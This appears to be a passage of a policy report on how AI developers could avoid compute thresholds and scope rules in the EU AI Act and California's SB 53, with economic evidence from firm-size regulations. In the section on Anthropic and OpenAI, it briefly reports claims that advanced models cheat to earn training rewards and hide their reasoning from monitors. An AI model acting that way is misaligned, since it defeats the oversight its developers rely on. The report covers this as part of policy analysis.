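The executive order set a threshold for training without saying whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below 10^26 operations, continued training it on general-purpose data, and called the second stage fine-tuning. The resulting model would have been much the same as one trained in a single longer run.

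Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to count fine-tuning only when it amounts to disguised retraining. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, and developers had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They set the cutoff at the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. In the scaling law they used, a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Reducing the error by 2 percent, enough to rule out chance, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute. They rounded the 14.4 percent increase up to 15 percent.

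That calculation covers adding more of the same general training, but fine-tuning can use data chosen for a particular skill and may achieve far more with less compute. The two researchers acknowledge in a footnote that one method greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

Reinforcement learning has since made the 15 percent figure look too high. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, took about 147,000 chip-hours. That is 5 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3, yet R1 rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. Chip-hours only roughly indicate the number of operations, but the share would have to triple to reach 15 percent.

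Other developers have used far more compute at this stage. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI presented the model as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A developer that did the same after a pre-training run of 6 × 10^25 operations would reach 1.2 × 10^26 and come under SB 53, which counts both stages. The European guidelines also count the compute a model uses to generate answers for its own reinforcement learning, because those answers are private synthetic data.

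For a developer that fine-tunes its own model, both laws are now stricter than Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. For other companies, the one-third test is looser than the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. If a company unconnected to DeepSeek had turned V3 into R1, it would have used far less than a third of V3's compute. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still have decided that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, but only by examining the model.

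### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Reinforcement learning has two related techniques. In kickstarting, a new system learns from a trained system's demonstrations and may surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier system to speed up the training of its successor. In all three, compute spent on the old model replaces some of the compute the new one would have needed.

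The estimate of up to ten times less compute combines several kinds of evidence and is better understood as an upper bound. In one experiment, a kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only two to five times less to surpass them. For distilled language models, several of the examples compare the size of student and teacher, which gives little evidence of how much compute the student saved. In the most direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos give, the best distilled models used 60 percent less compute than ordinary models with equal performance, a 2.5-fold reduction.

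Neither the executive order nor the AI Act mentioned reuse. The Commission's guidelines have since settled the main question in developers' favour by excluding the compute used to train a teacher model from the student's total. This has some logic, because one teacher may have many students, and a company that buys outputs from someone else's model cannot know how much compute went into training that model.

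The guidelines do count the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data, which can be substantial. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the teacher is three times the student's size, generating the data takes as much compute as training on it. If the teacher is ten times larger, generation makes up 77 percent of the total. Distillation can therefore fail to reduce the counted compute unless the data are public or the student learns much more from each token than it would from ordinary text.

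Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every student model whose teacher model exceeds the threshold. New York's early clause was a version of this, with the $5 million minimum to spare small projects. They cite a price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, so $5 million would pay for about 5 × 10^24. Alternatively, they suggest dividing the threshold by ten whenever a developer reuses a model, which would lower it to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. That seems too blunt, because AI-written text is now widespread online and almost every new language model learns from some of it. Regulators would need another threshold for how much reuse triggers the lower limit.

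A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it for internal use and sell only the student. SB 53 would still apply to the company, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer. But it would not need a transparency report for the student as long as the student itself stays below 10^26. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that a company in Europe cannot assume that a model it never releases is exempt.

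### Model expansion

A developer can build a larger model by copying the parameters of a smaller trained model into part of it, adding new parameters, and continuing training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it already works.

In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The method that saved 76 percent on an image model saved only 39 percent on BERT-Base, a language model. BERT-Base has around 100 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. No one has shown publicly that the savings are as large at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

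Expansion could help a developer avoid a threshold in two ways. First, the developer could claim that the small model and the larger one are separate, each with its own compute total below the threshold. The European guidelines rule this out by counting the compute used to train any parameters that a developer reuses as a starting point. SB 53 probably does so too, since enlarging a model is surely a material modification. Second, the developer could count all the compute correctly and still stay below the threshold because expansion uses compute efficiently.

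One proposal is to lower the threshold for models made by expansion to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in Europe, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to allow for the largest saving. Singling out expansion is hard to justify, because a developer that halves its compute through better data or a better design gets the same advantage, and nobody proposes to lower the threshold for that. Regulators worried about efficient training in general would do better to lower the threshold for everyone as methods improve.

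### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer. A developer can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute may replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute, at least if someone can check which answer is right.

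On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. No threshold in Europe or the United States would apply to it, because the laws count only the operations used in training.

The extra computation needed for inference limits how widely a developer can do this. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations uses about 10^11 to produce one token. With 1,000 times more inference, it would use 10^14 for each token of the final answer, compared with about 10^12 for the larger model it imitates. The developer saves almost 10^26 operations in training but would spend them all on extra inference after a trillion tokens, which a large chatbot service would produce within days. The extra computation hardly matters to a laboratory that wants to find a few hundred software vulnerabilities or solve one scientific problem, and such uses worry regulators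 more than ordinary chat does.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting the extra inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. This conversion is easy to get wrong. In their own example, they increase compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15, a factor of 10,000, but treat it as 1,000. A more basic difficulty is that the developer may not decide how much inference is used. A customer running an open-weight model on its own servers can ask it the same question a thousand times. The developer cannot know about this when it plans the training run, which is when compute thresholds are supposed to be easiest to apply.

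More recent work treats the omission as more serious. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that ability increasingly comes from how companies deploy a model: longer reasoning, software that lets the model use tools and remember earlier work, and compression that lets it run on consumer hardware. He calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." His paper reviews existing evidence but does not measure the trade-off anew, and its main example uses the same hundredfold saving in training. But developers have clearly moved in this direction since 2024. Models that reason at length were new when Pistillo and Villalobos mentioned OpenAI's o1 in a footnote, and they are now standard.

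The European Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold, which can partly make up for firms' ability to stay under it. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether to designate it. SB 53 doesn't give California officials the power to designate models below its threshold.

### One model trained in three ways

Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model and wants to add 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 would exceed the European threshold but reach only a ninth of California's, so every figure in the California column is multiplied by ten.

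| Extra training | EU: 9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 | California: 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| By the same firm | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model, and the firm is a frontier developer |
| By an independent second firm | Total above the threshold, but probably no provider with systemic-risk duties | Possibly a frontier model, but neither firm is a frontier developer |
| By the same firm, using distillation to save compute | Depends on the saving and on whether the data are public | Depends on the saving and on whether generating the data counts |

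In the first case, the firm must notify the Commission, whether the extra training takes place before or after release and even if a contractor does it. In California, the firm must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and it also has the heavier duties if its revenue is above the law's threshold.

In the second case, the new firm has added 22 percent of the original compute, which is less than a third, so under the Commission's test it does not become the provider of the modified model. The first firm's model remains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The second firm could add up to 3 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, with the same result. If a third firm then took over and the Commission compared its added compute with the modified model's total, that firm could add another 4 × 10^24.

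This works only if the second firm knows or can estimate how much compute the first one used. Otherwise the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 applies. Because 2 × 10^24 is 60 times that limit, the second firm would become a provider with the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It is also supposed to include the original training compute when it checks whether its version poses systemic risk, but it cannot estimate that number.

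The two firms must also be independent. If the second is working on behalf of the first, the Commission treats them as one. Even if the firms are unrelated, the Commission may attribute the change to the first firm if that firm kept control of the model's parameters, for example because the second firm fine-tuned the model through the first firm's online service. The Commission can also disregard the one-third test if the model has become significantly more capable.

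California's wording leaves a wider gap. One firm has used 9 × 10^25 operations and the other 2 × 10^25, so neither has used enough to be a frontier developer. The finished model may not even be a frontier model, because the statute counts modifications that "the developer" applies and has no rule for combining the work of two developers. In New York the firms would count as one if they acted in concert, but not if the second had simply downloaded the first firm's model.

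In the third case, training the student counts like any other training, so distillation helps only if it achieves the same improvement with less compute. If it saves 60 percent, the firm needs 8 × 10^23 operations instead of 2 × 10^24, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24. If it saves 90 percent, the firm needs 2 × 10^23, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24. Both totals are below the European threshold if the teacher's outputs are public. If the outputs are private and the teacher is ten times the student's size, generating them raises the totals to about 1.25 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^24, so only the 90 percent saving keeps the model below the threshold.

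SB 53 does not settle whether California counts the compute used to generate training data. If the state does count it, the result is the same with every number ten times higher. If it does not, either saving keeps the firm below 10^26. New York's repealed clause would have covered the student in some of these cases, but only if the teacher was itself a frontier model.

### Less compute for commercial reasons

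Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless the stronger model. OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pre-training, while for GPT-5 it put more effort into later training of a smaller model, where extra compute brought larger gains. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

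Regulation is an unlikely explanation. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the executive order had been revoked and SB 53 was still a bill, so no law with a threshold of 10^26 operations was in force. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users, which is reason enough to prefer one.

Training a model below a compute threshold has the same legal effect whatever the motive. If SB 53 had been in force, and GPT-4.5 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and GPT-5 with fewer, OpenAI would have owed a transparency report for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, the stronger model. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 was one of the best reasoning models of its time, but it took less than half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

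### Why no one has documented a case

This kind of avoidance would be hard to detect. Outsiders can look up a chip's specifications, but most leading developers no longer disclose how much compute they use. A company that planned a training run to stay below a threshold could also truthfully say that it was saving money.

The European threshold is also too low for a company that wants to lead the field to stay below it, and developers evidently find it worth crossing. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. Developers have less to avoid in California, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB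 53 required them.

Better evidence may come from enforcement. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office asks providers for their compute estimates and the assumptions behind them, it can see whether an unusual number of models fall just below 10^25.

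Firms' incentives could change if regulators move the thresholds. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the European threshold, but Bertuzzi reported in April that it had not committed to this. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions, though only the legislature can act on its advice. Raising a threshold would spare companies that have fallen behind the frontier. It would also bring the threshold closer to the amount of compute leading developers use, so cutting compute by 20 or 60 percent could decide whether a competitive model is covered.

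## Keeping a model outside a law's scope

A developer can train a model with ten times the EU's compute threshold and still have no duties under the AI Act if it never supplies or uses the model in the EU. The Act regulates specific activities, such as placing a model on the EU market, by companies in specific roles. A developer can avoid duties by changing where it offers a model, how it licenses the model or who uses it, without changing how it trains the model.

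### Three tiers of avoidance

Yew and colleagues sort ways of avoiding the AI Act into three tiers by how much of the law still applies afterwards. In the first, a firm leaves the Act's scope. In the second, it stays within scope but claims an exemption. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but moves into a category with lighter duties.

Training abroad is a first-tier example, though it affects only one duty. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but lawyers disagree about whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer could copy protected books onto servers in Texas, train a model there and sell it in Europe. One of the Act's recitals applies the duty wherever the training takes place, but recitals only guide courts and cannot override the articles.

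In "open-washing", the second-tier example, a firm claims the exemption for open-source models while withholding much of what others need to use the model.

Schools are an example of the third tier. The Act treats education as a high-risk field, and high-risk systems carry heavier duties than even the largest general-purpose models. A firm could therefore present a tutoring product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in classrooms. Yew and colleagues note that companies already promote models they call general-purpose to schools, though this may just be ordinary marketing. The tactic has limits because the Act counts the uses a provider advertises as part of a system's intended purpose. A company that sells a general assistant and lets teachers find uses for it has a better case that its product isn't high-risk than one that advertises a tool for marking exams.

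The taxonomy is mostly hypothetical. Yew and colleagues published it in June 2025, before the duties on general-purpose models began, and found little documented avoidance of the Act. They warned that courts might rule out some of the strategies. The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, and the answers may show how providers interpret the Act's scope.

### The open-source and research exemptions

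The provider of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these exemptions apply only if the licence lets others access, use, modify and distribute the model, the provider does not monetise it, and the parameters, architecture and usage information are public.

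Yew and colleagues describe several ways a firm could claim the open-source exemption while sharing little. It could require users to sign up, attach a restrictive licence, or release a model that almost nobody else can afford to run. Yew and colleagues also objected that the Act does not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after their paper, filled part of that gap by setting conditions for the licence.

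The exemption also ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with less than half the threshold of 10^25 operations, so it could qualify if its licence and published information meet the conditions. A model above the threshold can qualify only if its provider persuades the Commission that it poses no systemic risk. Open-washing might save a medium-sized developer some paperwork, but a frontier developer would still have to test its model and report serious incidents.

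The research exemption is broader. The Act does not apply at all to a model or system that its developer "specifically" built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this with the scientific exemption in the international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year for what it called research. They worry that a firm could label commercial work as research, keep the results to itself and later let them leak into its products.

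The wording leaves less room for this than they suggest. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary he revised in May 2026, stresses the words "specifically" and "sole" in the exemption and points out that the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither, so he borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to study deception or how neural networks work, but not a large model that a company uses to improve its training methods.

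Pistillo concedes that size is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. Purpose is also hard to establish, because a method discovered through basic research may be used in the next product. Unlike the open-source exemption, this one has no exception for systemic-risk models, but a company would struggle to show that it built a frontier general-purpose model for only one purpose.

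### Withholding a model from the EU

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, so an American company has the same duties as a French one. A company can't avoid those duties by moving its headquarters out of Europe; it has to keep the model off the EU market.

Delaying a model's EU release only postpones the Act's duties. Companies were already delaying European launches before the Act existed. Google put off a June 2023 EU launch of its Bard chatbot when Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information, then released it there in July, about two months after most of the world.

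In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of models with downloadable parameters, but not in the EU. The new version would handle images, audio and video as well as text. Meta's spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

Meta wrote an EU exclusion into its terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant the right to use the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt. The clause in the Llama 3.3 terms had little effect, because the 70-billion-parameter model was text only, as Meta told a user who asked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (ptrdvn, in *Is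 EU use permitted with THIS model?*). The exclusion did apply to both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, because they were multimodal.

The restriction depends on where the developer is based, not where people use the model. A Paris start-up may not build a product with Llama 4, but according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a Boston company may build the same product, even with engineers in its Paris office, and sell it to Parisians. The Boston company may also be a subsidiary of a French one, as long as its EU affiliates take no part in development or distribution.

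This probably does not take Meta outside the Act. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes use in the EU, whoever brings the model there becomes the provider instead. Meta excludes European developers but expressly allows others to sell products containing the model in Europe. If the Boston company sells such a product there, Meta may well remain the provider.

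Banning all European use would avoid the law more effectively. If the Boston company brought the model into the EU anyway, it would become the provider and have to document a training run it had not carried out and might know little about.

### Telling avoidance from caution

The timing suggests that Meta did not exclude European developers from Llama 4 mainly to escape the AI Act. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Meta had offered Llama 4 to European developers in April 2025, it would have had more than two years to meet those duties.

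Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" about the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. That was a fair description in April 2025, when the Commission had not yet published its guidelines or the final code of practice. Privacy law was another concern. In June 2024, a month before it announced the first exclusion, Meta paused plans to train on European users' posts because the Irish regulator asked it to. The Decoder also links the exclusion to Meta's campaign for clearer or looser rules, so the exclusion may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

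Staying out of a market because the law is unclear is ordinary caution, and it does not defeat the law's purpose if people in that market are not exposed to the product. A company avoids the law only if it keeps the benefits of the European market while shedding the duties that come with them.

Yew and colleagues describe a firm that runs its AI system outside the EU and has an employee there read the output, make a decision and send that decision to a European customer. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the firm could argue that the customer received a person's judgement. If the employee approves whatever the system recommends, the customer faces the same risks as if they had received the output directly, but without the Act's protection.

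Meta's licence is a little like this, because Europeans can use products built on a model that European companies may not build with. But Meta offers Llama free to most developers, so it has little European revenue to lose or protect. The exclusion also does little for safety, because anyone can copy downloaded parameters across a border, and a licence would hardly deter a criminal planning to attack a European hospital.

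### Models that only their developer uses

Developers usually work with their own models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. He pays particular attention to models that help design and train their successors, because those successors may be harder for people to understand and control.

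The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally. Under *Recital 97*, the duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. They do not apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the internal-use exception never covers these models, or only that they have heavier duties once they reach the market.

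Pistillo uses the distinction between a model and a system to argue that the Act often does cover internal use. A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. If a Californian laboratory lets engineers in its Dublin office use a coding agent based on an unreleased model, then on this reading the model is on the EU market, even though no customer has used it.

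The last step is the weakest because it relies on a recital. Article 2 applies "putting into service" to systems, not general-purpose models, and Pistillo himself points out, about a different recital, that recitals cannot override the articles. His best reply is that excluding internal models would be odd, because the law would then cover a company's weaker in-house systems but not its most powerful ones. He still calls the question open.

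| In-house use of a model | Likely position under the AI Act | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant for staff in California | Outside, if nobody uses its output in the EU | How far "output used in the Union" reaches |
| The same assistant, also used by staff in Dublin | Covered, on Pistillo's reading | Whether a recital can bring the model within scope |
| Generating training data for a model sold in the EU | Probably covered | Whether this is "essential" to the product |
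| Small model built only to study how neural networks work | Exempt as scientific research | Whether the results later feed into products |

The third case matters most for large developers. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for third parties. A company that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to train the one it sells would struggle to argue that this use is purely internal.

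The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model to use or on the market. Yet the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The two rules can be reconciled for a model on its way to market, since its provider has to assess risks throughout the lifecycle. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that never intends to do that may not have to notify the Commission.

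The Commission had said it would clarify how the duties apply during development. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's review, found no significant explanation of this in the final guidelines. If a company notifies the Commission about a model and then keeps it in-house, the Commission would know about the model but might not have authority over it.

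The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, covers internal use more fully. According to Pistillo, companies that sign it agree to proceed with developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must report how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and must consider its ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It also cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

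California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A model that stays in-house needs no public transparency report, so the public learns very little about any risks the developer reports to the state.

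The revenue test leaves a gap because investment does not count as revenue. A laboratory funded by investors that used its frontier model only for its own research would not be a "large" developer, so it would have no duty to manage risks from internal use. Such a company is less likely to reach the revenue threshold the more it restricts its models to internal use.

### The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI

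Internal use may become more common for reasons unrelated to regulation. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, 24 November 2026). She wrote that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones.

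The concerns are about safety. Researchers told Mills that the models have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Nothing in her report suggests that either company is considering internal use as a way to avoid regulation.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Several serious incidents that Mills attributes to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, support that view.

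If the companies did keep their best models in-house, their motive would not change the legal effect. Both would still have to manage the risks of internal use under SB 53, but they would not have to publish transparency reports for those models. Their position in Europe would depend on the unsettled questions about staff, systems and output.

Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which companies keep direct control of their strongest models but offer customers products built on them for business, science and mathematics. If the companies sold those products in Europe, the underlying models would probably fall under the AI Act, because they would be essential to a service for third parties. A laboratory that used its model only for its own research, outside the EU, would have a much stronger case that the Act does not apply.

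## Drafting techniques that resist avoidance

Tax authorities have dealt with split companies, redesigned products and foreign subsidiaries for much longer than AI regulators have, and economists have measured how firms respond to tax rules. A legislature can reduce what firms gain by staying below a threshold, or make the threshold harder to get around. Either approach reduces legal certainty, adds paperwork or strains relations with other governments.

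### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much stricter when a firm reaches 50 workers. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and report its employment contracts to the government in detail every month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied how many firms stay small to avoid these duties. They used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year, and focused on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic scales. They estimated that line and measured where the actual number of firms departed from it.

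They found a bulge of firms at 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer firms than expected from there to about 59. Beyond that, the straight line resumed at a lower level. American data have no such bulge. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of those with 52 stayed the same size.

Garicano and colleagues inferred from these distortions that the duties were equivalent in cost to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The bulge is clearer evidence than the cost estimate, which ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 percent depending on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2014) instead explained the same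 threshold as a one-off cost of about a year's salary plus a small payroll tax.

Firms just below 50 employees were more productive than their size would predict, because some of them would otherwise have grown. The exemption for small firms therefore also covered productive firms that had limited their growth to stay below 50 employees. A compute threshold could have the same effect, but it couldn't be measured this way because only tens of AI models are near the European threshold.

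### Sharp and gradual duties

Economists call a threshold a notch if cost jumps there, and a kink if cost starts rising at a different rate. The French rule is a notch. On the study's main estimates, hiring the 50th worker brings duties worth 0.209 of an average annual wage, or about €6,700, because the duties apply to the whole workforce at once. If the same 2.3 percent applied only to workers after the 49th, the 50th would add about €730, and far fewer firms would avoid hiring that worker.

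A notch can also create a range just above the line that nobody would choose. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50 percent of up to $2,000 in savings, but a couple with $30,001 got back only 20 percent. A couple saving the full $2,000 would lose $600 of the credit by earning that extra dollar, so they were better off earning $30,000 than $30,500. In real data, a few people still fall within such ranges. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) attributes patterns like this to obstacles that keep people from adjusting exactly.

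Finland tested whether a gradual tax would solve the problem. Until 2004, businesses with annual sales above €8,500 had to charge value-added tax (VAT) on all their sales. A reform that year phased the tax in above that threshold, cutting the bill for a business with sales of €10,000 and no deductible expenses from €2,200 to €250. Yet Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016), in *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*, found as many businesses below the threshold as before. The number fell sharply only after 2010, when the government let small businesses file once a year instead of monthly and claim the lower tax by ticking a box. Harju and colleagues estimated that the paperwork had cost each business about €1,600 a year.

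A gradual rule helps only if it phases in the burden that firms are trying to avoid. AI developers above a compute threshold owe reports, tests and disclosures, which are hard to scale the way a tax can be, since a partial transparency report is of little use. But a legislature could stagger the duties, requiring registration at one level of training compute, incident reporting at a higher one and outside testing at a third. Each threshold would then add fewer duties, so developers would have less reason to stay below it. California partly does this by applying its heavier duties only to developers above a revenue threshold, though the burden still jumps at that threshold.

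The lesson from Finland may not fully apply to AI developers. Most of the Finnish businesses had a single owner, who probably did the paperwork personally. A developer with a $100 million training run can hire people to fill in forms and is more likely to mind disclosure and delay.

### Adding up connected activity

Firms can also get below a threshold by splitting. When Japan introduced VAT in April 1989, businesses with sales under 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million, could use a simplified calculation that let many of them keep part of the tax they collected. Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, examined Japanese corporate groups before and after the change and found more of their companies just below the limit afterward. The tax influenced the founding of 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the new companies in these groups between July 1988 and March 1991. Groups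 often separated their transport divisions, which could run fairly independently. Some groups split for a gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year, and much of the response came within 18 months.

Japan already had a clause against splitting, but it did not cover sole proprietors. Whether a new company counted as part of its parent depended on its financing, shareholders and business. Onji concluded that groups could easily arrange these details to escape the clause.

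Canada uses a tighter clause for international money transfers, which banks must report if they reach C$10,000. Under the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), smaller transfers within 24 consecutive hours count as one if they total C$10,000 or more and the bank's employee knows that the same client is behind them. The Act exempts transfers to several recipients requested by pension funds, public hospitals and large listed companies, which have ordinary reasons to make many payments in a day. A client can still avoid the reporting requirement by spacing transfers more than 24 hours apart, or by using two banks that don't know about each other's transfers.

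The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same weakness, since a customer can rent from several unrelated operators. BIS could close this gap by requiring every operator to report its larger Chinese tenants to a central register, so that the agency could add up what each tenant rents across operators. Operators would then have to give a foreign government their customer lists, including many customers it has no interest in.

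For training compute, the relevant connection is between developers. California could copy New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert", which would add little burden for independent firms and would not require anyone to trace shareholdings.

### Looking through to the ultimate parent

Under a look-through rule, officials treat a company as they would its owner, so the owner can't avoid restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary. BIS's headquarters test and its suspended 50 percent rule both work this way. Sellers can apply a percentage threshold more easily than a test of control, but owners can also escape it more easily by selling shares.

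The diplomatic objection is serious because better drafting can't remove it. A Chinese-owned company registered in Malaysia is Malaysian under local law, employs local people and pays local tax, so Malaysia's government has good reason to object when Washington controls the company's purchases. Other countries can also copy the technique, as China did in response to the 50 percent rule. The United States was unwilling to accept the consequences of keeping that rule in force.

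A narrower look-through rule is more likely to last. The headquarters test covers only advanced chips, whereas the 50 percent rule extended restrictions on almost any American product to thousands of companies' affiliates, including many with no connection to AI.

### Controlling use instead of delivery

Rules that classify a product by its features invite redesign. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon came on the market. When Indonesia gave motorcycles favourable tax treatment, a three-wheeled motorcycle appeared with benches for up to eight passengers. Buyers used both vehicles as cars, so a tax on vehicles used to carry passengers would have covered them.

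A company can also get around a test at the moment of delivery by changing the product afterwards, as Yew and colleagues illustrate with a Chrysler model from 2001. Chrysler wanted the vehicle to count as a light truck because American environmental rules were less strict for trucks, but light trucks were subject to an import tax. The company therefore imported it as a passenger car and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts to make it a truck again, so each classification was correct when officials checked it.

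The November 2026 rule avoids both problems by making a chip's licence depend on who will use it remotely, and by requiring a new licence when that use changes. An official can check a chip's specifications once, but someone has to keep monitoring its use, which can change at any time. A use-based rule therefore depends on operators' honesty or on surveillance that honest customers will resent. Exemptions for harmless uses, such as the one for recommender systems, also create a new boundary that firms can exploit.

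### Combining several metrics

A second metric can strengthen or weaken a rule, depending on whether the drafter joins the two limits with "or" or "and". A designer has to stay under both limits if a licence requirement covers chips that exceed A or B, but only one of them if it covers chips that exceed A and B. BIS's 2022 chip rule used "and", so Nvidia only had to slow the links between chips to avoid the licence requirement.

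The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Computing gets cheaper over time, so the same training run could eventually have fallen below the cost threshold and no longer been covered.

Rules that join their limits with "or" catch a larger number of harmless products than rules that join them with "and". A ceiling on memory bandwidth alone might have stopped the H20, but it could also cover processors built for weather forecasting or databases. Drafters can reduce this problem by setting each ceiling high and adding a pair of lower limits that apply only when a chip exceeds both. BIS did roughly that in 2023 with TPP and performance density, though it left out memory.

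### A notification zone below the limit

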